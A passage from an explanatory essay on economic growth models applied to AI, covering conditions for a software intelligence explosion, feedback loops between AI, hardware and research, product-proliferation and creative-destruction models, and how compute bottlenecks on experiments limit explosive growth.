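The historical feedback loop between technology and population, in which better technology allowed more people to survive, produced accelerating growth, with r above 1. According to Forethought, the population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. It won't double again before 2040, as that pattern would require, because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer, even though technology kept improving. AI feedback could weaken in a similar way if developers decided to run fewer AI researchers than their chips allowed.

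### Why the threshold does not give a date

*Software intelligence explosion* is forecasters' term for a self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone, with computing hardware held fixed. In this simple model, it happens if r for software is above 1. Forethought estimates r at around 1 or slightly higher, so how the equation behaves near the threshold matters a lot.

The next table assumes that software quality initially doubles every year and that λ is 1.

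| r for software | Time for three doublings | Time for ten doublings | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.9 years | 27 years | never |
| 1 | 3 years | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 2.5 years | 5.9 years | 8.7 years |
| 2 | 1.9 years | 2.8 years | 2.9 years |

Over three doublings, an r of 0.8 and an r of 1.2 give fairly similar results, even though only the latter leads to a singularity. Over ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the gap between them is more than 20 years. An r of 1.01 meets the criterion for an explosion, but the singularity would take more than 140 years.

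An exact value of r would not be enough to predict the date of the singularity, because the date depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged and doubles T. With an r of 1.2, the singularity comes after 8.7 years if λ is 1 and after 17 years if λ is 1/2. Trammell and Korinek point out that the best-known estimates of r for the whole economy do not show whether λ and β are both high or both low, so these estimates help predict whether growth explodes but provide little information about when.

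The value of r is also unlikely to stay constant. Forethought expects it to fall below 1 eventually in any field, as the easier improvements run out and physical limits come closer, so acceleration is only the first part of an S-shaped curve. The peak growth rate depends on how far above 1 r is before it falls. If r stays at its initial value for ten doublings and then drops below 1, growth peaks at about three times its starting rate for an initial value of 1.2, and at 32 times for an initial value of 2.

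### When people still produce the goods

So far, A has measured the quality of AI software. Trammell and Korinek apply the same equation to a whole economy in which machines do the research but people are still needed to produce goods. Output is then proportional to A times the number of workers. If the economy spends a constant share of output on research machines, research input rises in proportion to output, and the growth rate again varies as A^(λ−β). Aghion and colleagues find a singularity under the same condition, which is β < 1 in their example because λ = 1.

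For the economy as a whole, r is about one third, well below the threshold. If the population is constant, growth fades as shown in the β = 3 column of the first table, even though research is fully automated.

If the population is growing at rate n, automation does raise long-run growth, though only slightly. Human researchers sustain growth of r × n. Research machines increase with technology as well as with population, so research input grows at g + n, and long-run growth has to satisfy

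g = r (g + n), which gives g = n × r/(1 − r)

With r at one third, this is half of population growth, up from a third without the feedback. A population growing by 1% a year would sustain technological growth of 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%. Each 1% improvement in technology increases research by 1%, which eventually improves technology by another third of a percent. That improvement increases research again, which adds a ninth of a percent, and so on. The additions sum to half a percent, so the feedback makes growth one and a half times as fast.

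This modest result is compatible with growth of 27% a year while the stock of chips doubles every ten months. The stock can grow that fast only while spending on chips rises as a share of output. Once that share levels off, the number of research machines can grow no faster than the economy, unless the machines improve faster than everything else.

The formula also becomes very sensitive to r as r approaches 1. At an r of 0.9, automating research would raise long-run growth from 0.9 to 9 times the rate of population growth. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why r might be higher for AI than for the people in the historical record.

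One reason λ could be higher for AI research is that a developer can spend money on one larger AI system, or on many that share information quickly. Money spent on human research always buys separate brains, which exchange information slowly through speech and writing. By analogy, anyone who assumed people must live on separate farmsteads would underestimate what a larger population can achieve, because people also gather in laboratories and cities.

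β could be lower too. Many discoveries combine older ideas, and the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl have argued that ideas get harder to find partly because a human brain can consider only small combinations at once. A large AI model might not share that limit.

According to the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of people went into research, which made ideas look harder to find than they were. Copying AI systems also avoids this decline, because a developer can copy its best system as many times as it likes. After correcting for the decline in ability, Ekerdt and Wu estimate r at about 0.6. That would still rule out an explosion, but automating research would then raise long-run growth from 0.6 to 1.5 times population growth.

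Applying AI research to AI itself is a more direct route to r above 1, since returns to research are much higher in chips and software than in the rest of the economy. Aghion and colleagues model this by separating technology for cognitive tasks from technology for physical ones. If AI improves its own cognitive technology with r above 1, that technology becomes infinite at a finite date. Output need not become infinite too, because producing most goods also requires physical work. In their example it does, but only because they assume that better cognitive technology speeds up physical research without limit. They doubt this assumption and mention the laws of thermodynamics as a possible reason for it to fail. Software could therefore improve explosively while the economy grows at an ordinary rate.

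### When machines also produce the goods

The feedback becomes stronger once machines do some of the production, because machines can then help to pay for more machines. Let K be the stock of capital, meaning all the machines and buildings that people have accumulated, and hold the population constant. Output Y and technological growth are then

Y ∝ A K^α

g ∝ A^(−β) K^ξ

The exponent α measures how much production depends on capital, so 1% more capital raises output by α%. The exponent ξ does the same for research, so 1% more capital speeds up technological growth by ξ%. Aghion and colleagues interpret the two exponents as the shares of production tasks and research tasks that machines can do.

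If people invest a constant share of output, capital eventually grows roughly in line with output. Substituting K for Y in the first equation gives K ∝ A K^α, and therefore

K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

With α at one third, 1% better technology ends up raising capital and output by 1.5%. The first 1% comes from the technology itself and the rest from the extra machines it pays for. Putting this into the research equation gives

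g ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

so growth explodes if

ξ/(1−α) > β

An explosion doesn't require full automation. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half of production and half of research, and β is 0.5. The left-hand side is then 1, twice what an explosion requires. The example assumes that more machines on the automated tasks can make up for a shortage of people on the others.

A β of 0.5 is optimistic for a whole economy. With β = 3 and λ = 1, complete automation of research brings the left-hand side to only 1.5 if α stays at one third. The feedback would become explosive only if machines also took over enough of production to raise α above two thirds, or above five sixths if they did only half of the research.

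The derivation assumes that capital rises automatically with output, but machines have to be built, and their stock falls further and further behind as growth accelerates. Aghion and colleagues tried to prove that the condition holds despite this lag. The condition was right, but their published proof contained a mistake, which Trammell noticed and corrected. Jones's *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026) gives a shorter proof, which OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced in December 2025.

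The model's proof starts by replacing K with k = K^(1−α) and A with a = A^β, which removes the diminishing returns from each equation. If machines never wear out, what remains is

dk/dt ∝ a^(1/β)

da/dt ∝ k^(ξ/(1−α))

Each quantity now drives only the other. Multiplying the two exponents gives the *loop gain*, ξ/((1−α)β), which measures how much of an improvement in technology returns to it through capital. The proof shows that if the loop gain is above 1, da/dt eventually rises enough faster than a that a reaches infinity at a finite date. Depreciation cannot prevent this, because investment eventually far exceeds it.

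Capital's lag behind output postpones the singularity. In the example where machines do all the research and people remain essential for production, the time left until the singularity at any given growth rate ends up about twice as long as it would be if capital kept pace with output.

Full automation of production is a special case because machines can then multiply without new ideas. If technology improves at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to AI, output growth rises exponentially, because better technology lets each machine build more machines per year, but it stays finite at every date. If machines also contribute to research, Trammell and Korinek find a singularity for any value of β, however hard ideas are to find, because the research workforce keeps growing and its discoveries make the machines multiply faster.

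Natural resources weaken this result less than one might expect. If resources earn 5% of income, α can rise to 0.95, and with β = 3 growth explodes if ξ exceeds 0.15. Resources could become scarcer as machines multiplied, which would raise the resource share of income and lower α. But with fully automated research and λ = 1, growth would keep accelerating until resources earned a third of income.

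### Technologies that improve one another

A model with a single technology level cannot represent an economy in which software improves much faster than construction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) divides technology into AI and everything else. Better AI multiplies the effective number of researchers in other fields, and progress in other fields multiplies the effective number of AI researchers.

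One two-sector model uses a λ of 0.8 in both sectors. It uses a β of 3.1 for general technology and, based on evidence from semiconductors, 0.4 for AI. The ratio r = λ/β is therefore about 0.26 for general technology and 2 for AI. A 1% improvement in AI eventually raises general technology by 0.26%, which raises AI by a further 0.52%. Because this is less than the original 1%, growth settles at a steady rate. If the number of people doing research grows by 1% a year, general technology grows at 1.6% a year in the long run and AI at 5.2%. In the model's simulations, AI first grows much faster than this for around ten years.

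Almeida and colleagues conclude that a growth explosion is not imminent. But in the model, better AI never adds to the number of *AI* researchers, which is the feedback that matters most for that question. If it did so in proportion to its quality, AI would have an r of 2 in its own research, and growth would explode even without the other sector's contribution. The singularity could still be decades away. Starting from 5.2% growth, AI's own feedback would take 48 years to produce one, or less with the other sector's contribution.

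They also report that both kinds of technology would shrink if the number of human researchers fell by 1% a year. Their equations do not support this, because research in those equations always adds to technology. With fewer and fewer researchers, growth would slow toward zero but stay positive. They are right, though, that a model without AI's feedback on its own research still depends on population growth.

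Davidson and colleagues include that feedback in a network with four parts: software research, hardware research, general research and the production of goods. AI does some share of the work in each part. The condition for explosive growth is

fY + fS rS + fH rH + fA rA/(1−α) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks AI does in production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (A). Each r is the returns to research in that field, and α is again the exponent on capital in production.

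The condition makes sense if AI labour equals software efficiency times hardware efficiency times the quantity of hardware the economy can afford. Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. If AI does half of software research, the input to that research rises by 0.5%, and software efficiency eventually rises by 0.5rS%. Hardware efficiency works the same way. If AI does a share fY of production tasks, output rises by fY% once investment has caught up. General research raises output by fA rA%, which capital accumulation multiplies by 1/(1−α). All four changes add to AI labour, so if they total more than 1%, each round of feedback is larger than the last.

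The simpler conditions are special cases. If AI does all software research but no other research, the formula becomes rS > 1. If AI works only in general research, it becomes the condition on ξ, α and β. For full automation, a Forethought note gives a simple rule, which is to add up the r values of all the active feedback loops. A loop too weak to cause an explosion alone can therefore still help to cause one when combined with others. The note draws on then-forthcoming mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Tom Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors.

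The shares needed for an explosion differ greatly between fields. Suppose r is about 1 for software, close to Forethought's estimate, 5 for hardware, as Trammell and Korinek calculate for semiconductors, and one third for general research, with α also at one third. Any one of these shares is then enough to satisfy the condition:

| Where AI does the work | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| All four parts of the network | 13% |
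| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Software research only | about 100% |

At full automation, the four terms of the condition are 1, 1, 5 and 0.5. They sum to 7.5, and 13% of that is roughly 1. Two thirds of the total comes from hardware, so the low threshold depends mainly on how long chips keep improving as readily as they have in the past. Forethought puts the value for chips at about 4 after accounting for the easier improvements running out. It lowers the figure further because experts think current chipmaking methods are approaching fundamental limits, but still expects a value comfortably above 1.

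The economy does not appear to have passed the 13% threshold, even though computers already do a great deal of work, because models of this type weight each task by what firms spend on it. If labour earns two thirds of income, 13% automation in production means that about 9% of all income goes to AI, while spending on AI chips and data centres is only approaching 1% of world output.

Forethought gives rough odds for the feedback loops, assuming AI has fully automated each one and nobody deliberately slows it down. The chance of acceleration is about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip design together, and 90% if robots also build the chip factories. The 90% figure is high because robots that can do all the work of building robots already bring the total to 1 in the network condition, so even a slight improvement in technology puts it above 1. The odds would rise further if the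 loops were independent, but they share weaknesses. For example, all of them would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research.

### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in the other three parts of the network, and the equations reach a singularity within six years.

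With the values above, the left-hand side of their condition comes to about 1.3. Software contributes 1 and hardware 0.25, even though AI does only a twentieth of hardware research. If r for software were below about 0.7, the total would drop below 1 and there would be no explosion. Forethought considers anything from 0.5 to 2 reasonable for software, so the result is sensitive to a very uncertain value.

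The share of output that people invest affects the date of the singularity but isn't part of the condition for explosive growth. Investing half as much would mean fewer machines at every level of output, but a 1% rise in output would still pay for 1% more of them, so the feedback would be as strong as before. But it would start from a smaller base, and growth would be slower at first. In the one-sector formula, halving the initial growth rate doubles the time to a singularity. Investment rates therefore matter much more for the six-year figure than for the finding that growth would explode.

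The condition is also hard to turn into dates because it adds up feedback loops that run at very different speeds, without adjusting for the delays. A developer can use a software improvement within days or weeks, but a better chip design has to wait for a factory to make the chips, and a better general technology may take decades to spread through an economy.

The six years also begin only once AI has taken over all software research, so predicting a calendar date would require a separate forecast of when that will happen.

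## Fully endogenous models in which more researchers do not speed growth

Jones's semi-endogenous model was one response to the finding that growth had stayed flat while research employment multiplied. Other growth theorists kept the idea that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth, and looked for reasons why adding more might not speed it up. Whatever kept additional human researchers from speeding up growth might also keep AI researchers from doing so.

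### A ceiling on parallel research

Adding people doesn't always speed up research, because one experiment may have to finish before anyone can design the next. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell (2025) finds it plausible that no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Trammell and Korinek represent this by letting growth rise with research input only up to a maximum. In effect, β is zero and λ falls towards zero as the workforce grows.

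Suppose the maximum is 3% a year and growth follows

g = 3% × R/(R + 0.5)

This gives the usual 2% when R is 1. Ten times as many researchers raise growth to 2.9%, and a hundred times as many raise it to just under 3%. In the feedback case, where research input rises in proportion to technology, growth creeps up towards 3% over a century:

| Year | Technology, humans only | Technology after tenfold jump | Technology in feedback case | Growth rate in feedback case |
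|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 17 | 13 | 2.9% |

Without the ceiling, the feedback case would reach a singularity in year 50.

A ceiling of 3% is probably too high to explain why growth stayed flat while American research employment rose fivefold. With a fifth as many researchers, the formula gives growth of only 0.9%. To match that record, the ceiling must be barely above 2%, so automated research could add almost nothing to growth.

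Trammell and Korinek trace this kind of model to two papers. Lashkari (2023), in *Innovation Policy in Theories of Knowledge Diffusion and Selection*, uses a strict upper bound. Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, has no strict bound, but returns that diminish steeply. In Young's model, the labour that a firm must invest in the next version of its product is

labour = f × e^(k s)

where s is the new version's quality divided by the old version's, and f and k are constants. Each tenfold increase in labour therefore adds the same fixed amount to s, and the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of s. Suppose a new version comes out every ten years, k is 2, and quality currently grows at 2% a year. Investing ten times as much labour in each product would raise growth to about 9%. Investing a million times as much would raise it only to about 21%.

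Better technology might raise the ceiling. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI researchers may lose less than people do by working in parallel, and that better hardware could reduce the loss further. The effect depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it starts at 3% a year and rises in proportion to A^0.1, and researchers are so plentiful that growth is always at the ceiling, the equations reach a singularity after 333 years. For software with a ceiling that starts at one doubling a year, the same exponent gives 14 years. If the ceiling rises only with the logarithm of technology, technology grows double-exponentially. Trammell and Korinek think that choosing between these possibilities is speculative for now.

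### Spreading researchers over more products

Young attributes the flat record to researchers being spread across more solutions to the same problem, rather than to steeply diminishing returns. Young starts from a 1935 observation by Seabury Gilfillan, a historian of ships, that inventors often solve the same problem in many different ways. For example, James Watt needed a device to guide the piston rod of a steam engine, and a 1901 book listed 20 such devices. A bigger market supports more of these parallel solutions. Buyers benefit from the choice, but each solution needs its own researchers to keep improving it.

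Economists call this *product proliferation*: as the research workforce grows, it spreads over more products, so the effort per product stays the same. A simple version divides technology into two parts:

A = q N^ν

Here q is the average quality of a product, N is the number of products, and ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how much people gain from variety. If ν is 0.25, doubling the number of products is worth as much as raising the quality of every product by 19%. In growth rates, the equation becomes

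g = g_q + ν × growth rate of N

If N is proportional to R, the number of researchers per product stays constant, so quality grows at the same rate g_q whatever the size of the workforce. When the workforce is constant, N is constant and all growth comes from quality. Setting g_q to 2% therefore matches the starting point of the two thought experiments.

After the tenfold jump, there are eventually ten times as many products, so technology is 10^ν times as high as it would have been, and growth returns to 2%. As in a semi-endogenous model, the jump has only a level effect. In the feedback case, research input and the number of products both grow at the same rate as technology, so

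g = g_q + νg, which gives g = g_q/(1 − ν)

With ν at 0.25, growth settles at 2.7% a year. In Young's model and most others like it, ν equals 1/(θ − 1), where θ measures how readily buyers switch between products. A firm that raises its price by 1% loses about θ% of its sales.

| ν | θ | Eventual gain from tenfold jump | Growth in feedback case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.3 times | 2.2% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1.8 times | 2.7% |
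| 0.5 | 3 | 3.2 times | 4% |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 7.9 times | 20% |

The formula breaks down when ν reaches 1. If new products take some time to appear, growth is double-exponential when ν equals 1 and hyperbolic when ν is higher, because each new product makes the economy productive enough to support more than one further product. So product proliferation rules out an explosion in the feedback case only if the value of variety, ν, is below 1.

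Delays also make the tenfold jump more valuable. Until firms have launched the new products, the extra researchers work on the old ones and improve them faster. If λ is 1 and the gap between the number of products and its new level, measured in doublings, halves every five years, quality ends up permanently about twice as high as it would have been without the delay. For about a decade, the resulting boom would look much like the one in a semi-endogenous model.

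In Young's model, cheaper AI researchers would lead to more products rather than faster improvement of each one. A firm raises quality until another 1% would increase its research bill by the same percentage as its sales, which happens when k × s = θ − 1. The constant f, which sets the overall cost of research, does not appear in that condition. If AI made all research ten times cheaper, f would fall by a factor of ten and ten times as many firms could afford to enter the market, but each would improve its product at the same pace as before. For the same reason, Young finds that a government cannot raise long-run growth by paying a fixed share of every firm's research costs, although it can by paying a larger share for larger improvements.

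AI that lowered k would raise growth, because it would make large improvements easier relative to small ones. In the example with a new version every ten years, cutting k by 10% would raise growth from 2% to 3.1%. Copying researchers of the same ability mostly lowers f, so the model gives little reason to expect faster growth from it. AI researchers who could find big improvements that people miss would lower k as well, which gives some reason to expect faster growth.

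Young's result also requires that launching one product doesn't make it easier to launch the next. If it did, as in Romer's model, the number of products would grow at a rate that depended on the size of the workforce, and the scale effect would return. Young describes the case where a larger workforce has exactly zero effect on growth as a knife-edge, and notes that a larger workforce could even lower growth if buyers with more products to choose from responded less to improvements in any one of them.

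### Faster innovation and shorter monopolies

A third group of models limits growth through the incentive to innovate. A firm that invents a better product earns monopoly profits only until somebody else improves on it, a process that economists call *creative destruction*. The value of an innovation is roughly

value = yearly profit / (interest rate + yearly chance of replacement)

Suppose an innovation earns $1 million a year until a better product replaces it, which takes five years on average. At an interest rate of 5%, the innovation is worth $4 million. If AI researchers shortened the average wait to six months, it would be worth about $490,000. A firm that had to spend $4 million to develop it wouldn't do so, so innovation cannot become that fast unless it also becomes cheaper.

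Trammell and Korinek point out that many of these models already assume that capital does all the research, an assumption economists adopted for convenience long before anyone expected AI to make it realistic. Growth does not explode in these models because it was never limited by a shortage of researchers. The cost of an innovation rises in proportion to the profit it brings, so firms choose the same pace of innovation no matter how much capital they have.

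This limit no longer prevents explosive growth if AI lowers the cost of an innovation relative to its profit. If the product above cost $400,000 to develop instead of $4 million and everything else stayed the same, firms would keep investing until a new version arrived every five months, and growth would be about 12 times as fast. The limit applies only to research that has to pay for itself, so a government could fund faster progress than firms would find profitable.

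In an appendix, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a model in which automating part of research reduces growth. Innovation in the model has two stages. A new general technology appears as a by-product of people using the last one, and human researchers then have to invent a product that uses it. Nobody can work on the next product until the next general technology appears, so a successful inventor is safe from being replaced until then. AI speeds up the first stage, which shortens this period and makes the invention less valuable, so people do less research in the second stage.

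They conclude that if AI makes the first stage instantaneous, human research falls to zero and growth stops. But their equations imply that both continue. The condition that determines human research becomes the one in the ordinary model of creative destruction, where firms still find some research worthwhile. Growth can slow, however. Suppose each innovation raises productivity by 20%, firms charge 11% more than their costs, the interest rate is 5%, and the entire workforce would take a year on average to complete the second stage. If the first stage takes five years on average, 14% of the workforce does research whenever there is a new technology to work on, and growth averages 1.5% a year. If the first stage takes no time, the share falls to 7% and growth to 1.3%.

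That loss is small, and Aghion, Jones and Jones give two reasons to doubt that it would last. If AI could also do the second stage, growth could become explosive again. And if speeding up the first stage cost money, nobody would keep paying for it once the human research that depended on it had stopped.

In a related theory by the economists Dinopoulos and Syropoulos, more researchers do not speed growth because of rent-seeking. As Trammell summarises it, a growing population brings more research capacity, but also more effort to capture or protect profits, and the two cancel out. If AI made research cheaper, it would presumably make this effort cheaper too, for example by doing the work of patent lawyers.

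### Full automation under a ceiling

None of these mechanisms keeps growth slow once machines can do all the work of production. They limit how fast technology improves, but the machines could still multiply, and output would then grow double-exponentially even if technology improved at a steady rate.

Suppose the stock of machines initially grows by 10% a year and technology grows at its ceiling of 3% a year. The stock's growth rate doubles every 23 years, reaching 20% in year 23 and 40% in year 46. After 50 years there are about 110,000 times as many machines, rather than 148 times if growth had stayed at 10%.

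Scarce natural resources would slow this down. If resources earn 5% of income, output grows 20 times as fast as technology, so a 3% ceiling on technology growth would allow output to grow 60% a year. This growth is only exponential, but the economy would still double about every 14 months.

This model avoids a singularity only if the ceiling applies to technology as a whole. If it applies only to quality, and more machines doing research also means more products, growing variety can still produce a singularity. For example, assume that a constant share of the machines do research, variety makes machine-building more efficient, and ν is 0.25. If quality grows at 2% a year and the stock of machines starts out growing at 10%, the equations reach a singularity after 29 years. Any ν above zero eventually leads to one, unless scarce resources prevent it. So even if product proliferation prevents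 an explosion while people are still needed to produce goods, it may not do so once they aren't.

### The case for making fewer products

Trammell noticed an awkward implication of the product-proliferation models. If a constant number of researchers per product produces constant growth, then anyone who wants faster growth should put more researchers on fewer products.

Suppose ν is 0.25 and λ is 1, and a government closed nine tenths of all product lines and moved their researchers to the remaining tenth. The loss of variety would immediately cut technology by 44%. But each remaining product would have ten times as many researchers, so quality would grow at 20% a year instead of 2%. The economy would make up the loss in a little over three years, and after ten years it would be 3.4 times as productive as if the government had done nothing.

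A planner would have no reason to stop at nine tenths. By shrinking the range of products towards zero quickly enough, they could make output infinite in as short a time as they liked. This extreme result assumes that products are infinitely divisible and that researchers can switch between them instantly. Trammell argues that cutting variety would remain extremely desirable even with realistic frictions. This is hard to believe, because any country, company or charity could have tried it at any time.

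Trammell (2026), in *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects*, puts a number on the problem. Under standard assumptions, permanently reducing variety to its level in the early modern period would do people as much good as multiplying the level of their consumption by about 100. (Schumpeterian models take their name from Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who popularised the term "creative destruction".)

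The standard explanation for why firms don't do this is that each needs some monopoly power to recover the cost of innovating, and launching a slightly different product is an easy way to get it. Trammell's example is that there are many brands of pencils even though few people use pencils to express their personality. Young had already found that a free market supplies too many products and improves each of them too slowly. But it would be surprising if everybody had missed a market failure so large that correcting it would raise consumption a hundredfold.

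Trammell sees two ways to keep the theory, with opposite implications for AI.

One option is to accept that extra researchers on the same product achieve very little, as in the models with a ceiling. Concentrating researchers on fewer products would then bring only a small gain, so the range of products could be about right. Automated research would raise growth slightly at most, and even full automation of production would lead only to double-exponential growth, which could take decades to become very fast.

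The other is to accept that the economy has been this inefficient, and that human researchers could have produced explosive growth long ago by working together on a few products. AI researchers that coordinated better than competing firms could still produce it, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago. In the example above, AI researchers might take over after the government has closed nine tenths of product lines. If their number then rises in proportion to technology while the number of products stays fixed, the singularity comes after about nine years. Without the closures, but with the number of products still fixed, it comes after 50 years, as in Romer's model.

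Trammell considers the second option much less plausible. But it is somewhat relevant to AI companies, which already concentrate large research teams on a few models. A company that could run a million AI researchers could assign all of them to improving its next model. If the theory were right about everything except AI companies, software could improve explosively while the rest of the economy kept spreading its researchers thinly.

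Trammell has become more doubtful about the first option as well. In 2025 he wrote that a ceiling on growth per product "doesn't seem so crazy to me". The abstract of the 2026 paper calls such severely diminishing returns "empirically questionable" and says they come close to ruling out scale effects by assumption. If more researchers could hardly speed up progress on a given product, growth theorists would not need product proliferation to explain why growth has stayed flat.

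The returns may also have to diminish more steeply than Young assumed. His formula prevents infinite output, but it doesn't bring the market's range of products close to the ideal. According to Young, the best value of s is the market's value divided by 1 − B, where B is the weight people give to the next generation of products relative to the present one. With a new version every ten years, k at 2 and people discounting the future by 3% a year, B is about 0.74. The ideal economy would then have roughly a thousandth as many products as the market economy and grow at about 16% a year instead of 2%.

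### The defenders' reply

*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed reply. Philippe Aghion helped create the fully endogenous family of models, and Trammell and Jones both commented on the paper.

Their model separates *research*, which creates new products, from *development*, which improves existing ones. Firms eventually run out of ways to improve a product, but research keeps creating new products that they can improve. Camera makers, for example, refined film cameras until there was little left to refine. Digital cameras then gave them sensors and image-processing software to improve. Ideas can therefore get harder to find for every product while the economy grows at a constant rate.

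Growth in the model comes partly from variety, which depends on population growth, and partly from quality, which doesn't. After fitting the model to data on American businesses, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues estimate that growth in income per person would fall from 2% to 1.78% a year if population growth fell from 1% to zero. With zero population growth, a semi-endogenous model with no automation would predict that income growth eventually stops. If AI researchers counted as extra people, the same estimate could be applied to a rise in population growth. Each additional percentage point would add 0.22 points to income growth, so in the feedback case income growth would settle at about 2.3%.

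AI could have a larger effect by changing the cost of research (inventing new products) relative to the cost of development (improving existing ones). The pace at which firms improve their products depends on this ratio, so growth would stay the same if AI made both ten times cheaper. If AI mainly made development cheaper, growth would rise. In the model, a subsidy covering 10% of development costs raises long-run growth by half a percentage point. If AI mainly made research cheaper, more firms would enter the market, each would earn less from improving its own product, and growth would fall.

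Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues deal with Trammell's objection by adopting Lashkari's upper bound on how fast anyone can improve a product. They set the bound high enough that firms in a market economy never reach it, so it doesn't affect the growth rates above. It is there only to stop a planner from achieving infinite growth by concentrating researchers on a vanishingly small range of products.

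This removes the infinity, but how much inefficiency remains depends on where the bound lies. If the bound is only slightly above the pace firms already achieve, the present range of products may be about right, but AI cannot speed up quality growth by much. If it is far above that pace, AI could speed up growth a lot, but so could a government that restricted variety, and Trammell's question about why nobody has tried this again needs an answer. Defenders of the theory would need to measure the bound to know which problem they have, and the paper's calibration cannot measure it because firms in the model never reach it.

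The model also requires new products to start at a fixed fraction of the average quality of existing ones. As average quality rises, each generation of new products has to start out better than the last without costing more to invent, relative to the size of the economy. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption quality growth would stall and the model would become semi-endogenous. In that sense, their model moves the disagreement about β from improving existing products to inventing new ones.

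Other defences have their own problems. Trammell credits Pietro Peretto, another leading economist in this tradition, with models that no longer need research productivity to keep pace exactly with technology, but thinks they make the problem of excess variety worse. Changing the assumptions about what people want might also help. If people quickly had enough of any one product, a few excellent products would be a poor substitute for many ordinary ones, and cutting variety would be less attractive. But additional variety would then become increasingly valuable as people grew richer, and growth would accelerate unless new products also became harder to make at just the right rate. Trammell considers this fine-tuning ad hoc.

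## How bottlenecks change each family's prediction

AI research requires experiments as well as researchers. Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model, and a developer that runs ten times as many AI researchers cannot automatically run ten times as many tests. Some of the work may also still need people. Most of the calculations so far leave out both bottlenecks, because in them research input grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers.

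### The ceiling on research input

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing power. A laboratory that minimizes the cost of its research will then use about 20% more computing power per researcher if σ is 2, about 5% more if σ is 0.5, and no more if σ is 0, because each researcher then needs a fixed amount of computing power. Economists call inputs *substitutes* if σ is above 1 and *complements* if it is below 1.

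Let E be the number of experiments and L the amount of AI labour, both equal to 1 at the start, and let s be the share of research spending that goes on experiments. The standard formula for research input is then

R = (s E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. With E stuck at 1, research input can never exceed

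ceiling = (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

The limit that experiments place on research input depends on how far σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments, is below 1. If experiments take half of the budget, unlimited AI labour would raise research input by only 35% when σ is 0.3 and would double it when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.9, the limit is 512 times the starting level, which a developer might not approach for years.

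With s and σ both at one half, the tenfold jump in researchers multiplies research input by 1.8 instead of 10. If λ is 1, growth rises from 2% to 3.6%, and it stays there permanently if β is zero. If β is 3, growth is back at 2% after seven and a half years. The jump eventually leaves technology 22% higher than it would otherwise have been, compared with 115% higher without the bottleneck.

The effect on the feedback case, in which AI labour rises in proportion to technology, is more dramatic:

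| β | AI labour is the only input | Number of experiments is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | singularity in year 33 | singularity in year 67 |
| 0 | singularity in year 50 | growth rises towards 4% |
| 0.5 | singularity in year 100 | growth fades to 1.4% by year 100 |
| 3 | growth fades to 0.4% by year 100 | growth fades to 0.3% by year 100 |

With bottlenecks, the Romer-type model still predicts permanently higher growth, but not explosive growth. The semi-endogenous model with β at 0.5 no longer predicts explosive growth either, and its growth starts to fade immediately. Only a negative β still produces a singularity.

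Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the general conditions for explosive growth. If σ is above 1, growth explodes when r is above 1, as it does without a bottleneck. If σ is exactly 1, the threshold for r rises to 1/(1−s), which is 2 when experiments take half of the budget. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier to find. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. With β at −0.5 and growth starting at 2%, this would take 100 years.

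### Can thinking replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of staff and computing power responded to prices.

Over that decade, computing power became far cheaper relative to staff, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. If the two were complements, companies would have bought only somewhat more computing power, and the share spent on people would have grown. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes experiments and researchers strong substitutes. That result isn't absurd, because a clever researcher can design a test more carefully or skip it.

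But an improvement that works on a small model may do nothing for a large one. If experiments have to grow along with the models, a given amount of computing power allows fewer useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, which replaces raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research computing power divided by the computing power it uses to train its models. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a falling share of their budgets on staff, as they would if they could not replace experiments with more thinking. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, so the sensible reading is that σ is close to zero. In that case, extra researchers add almost nothing without extra frontier experiments.

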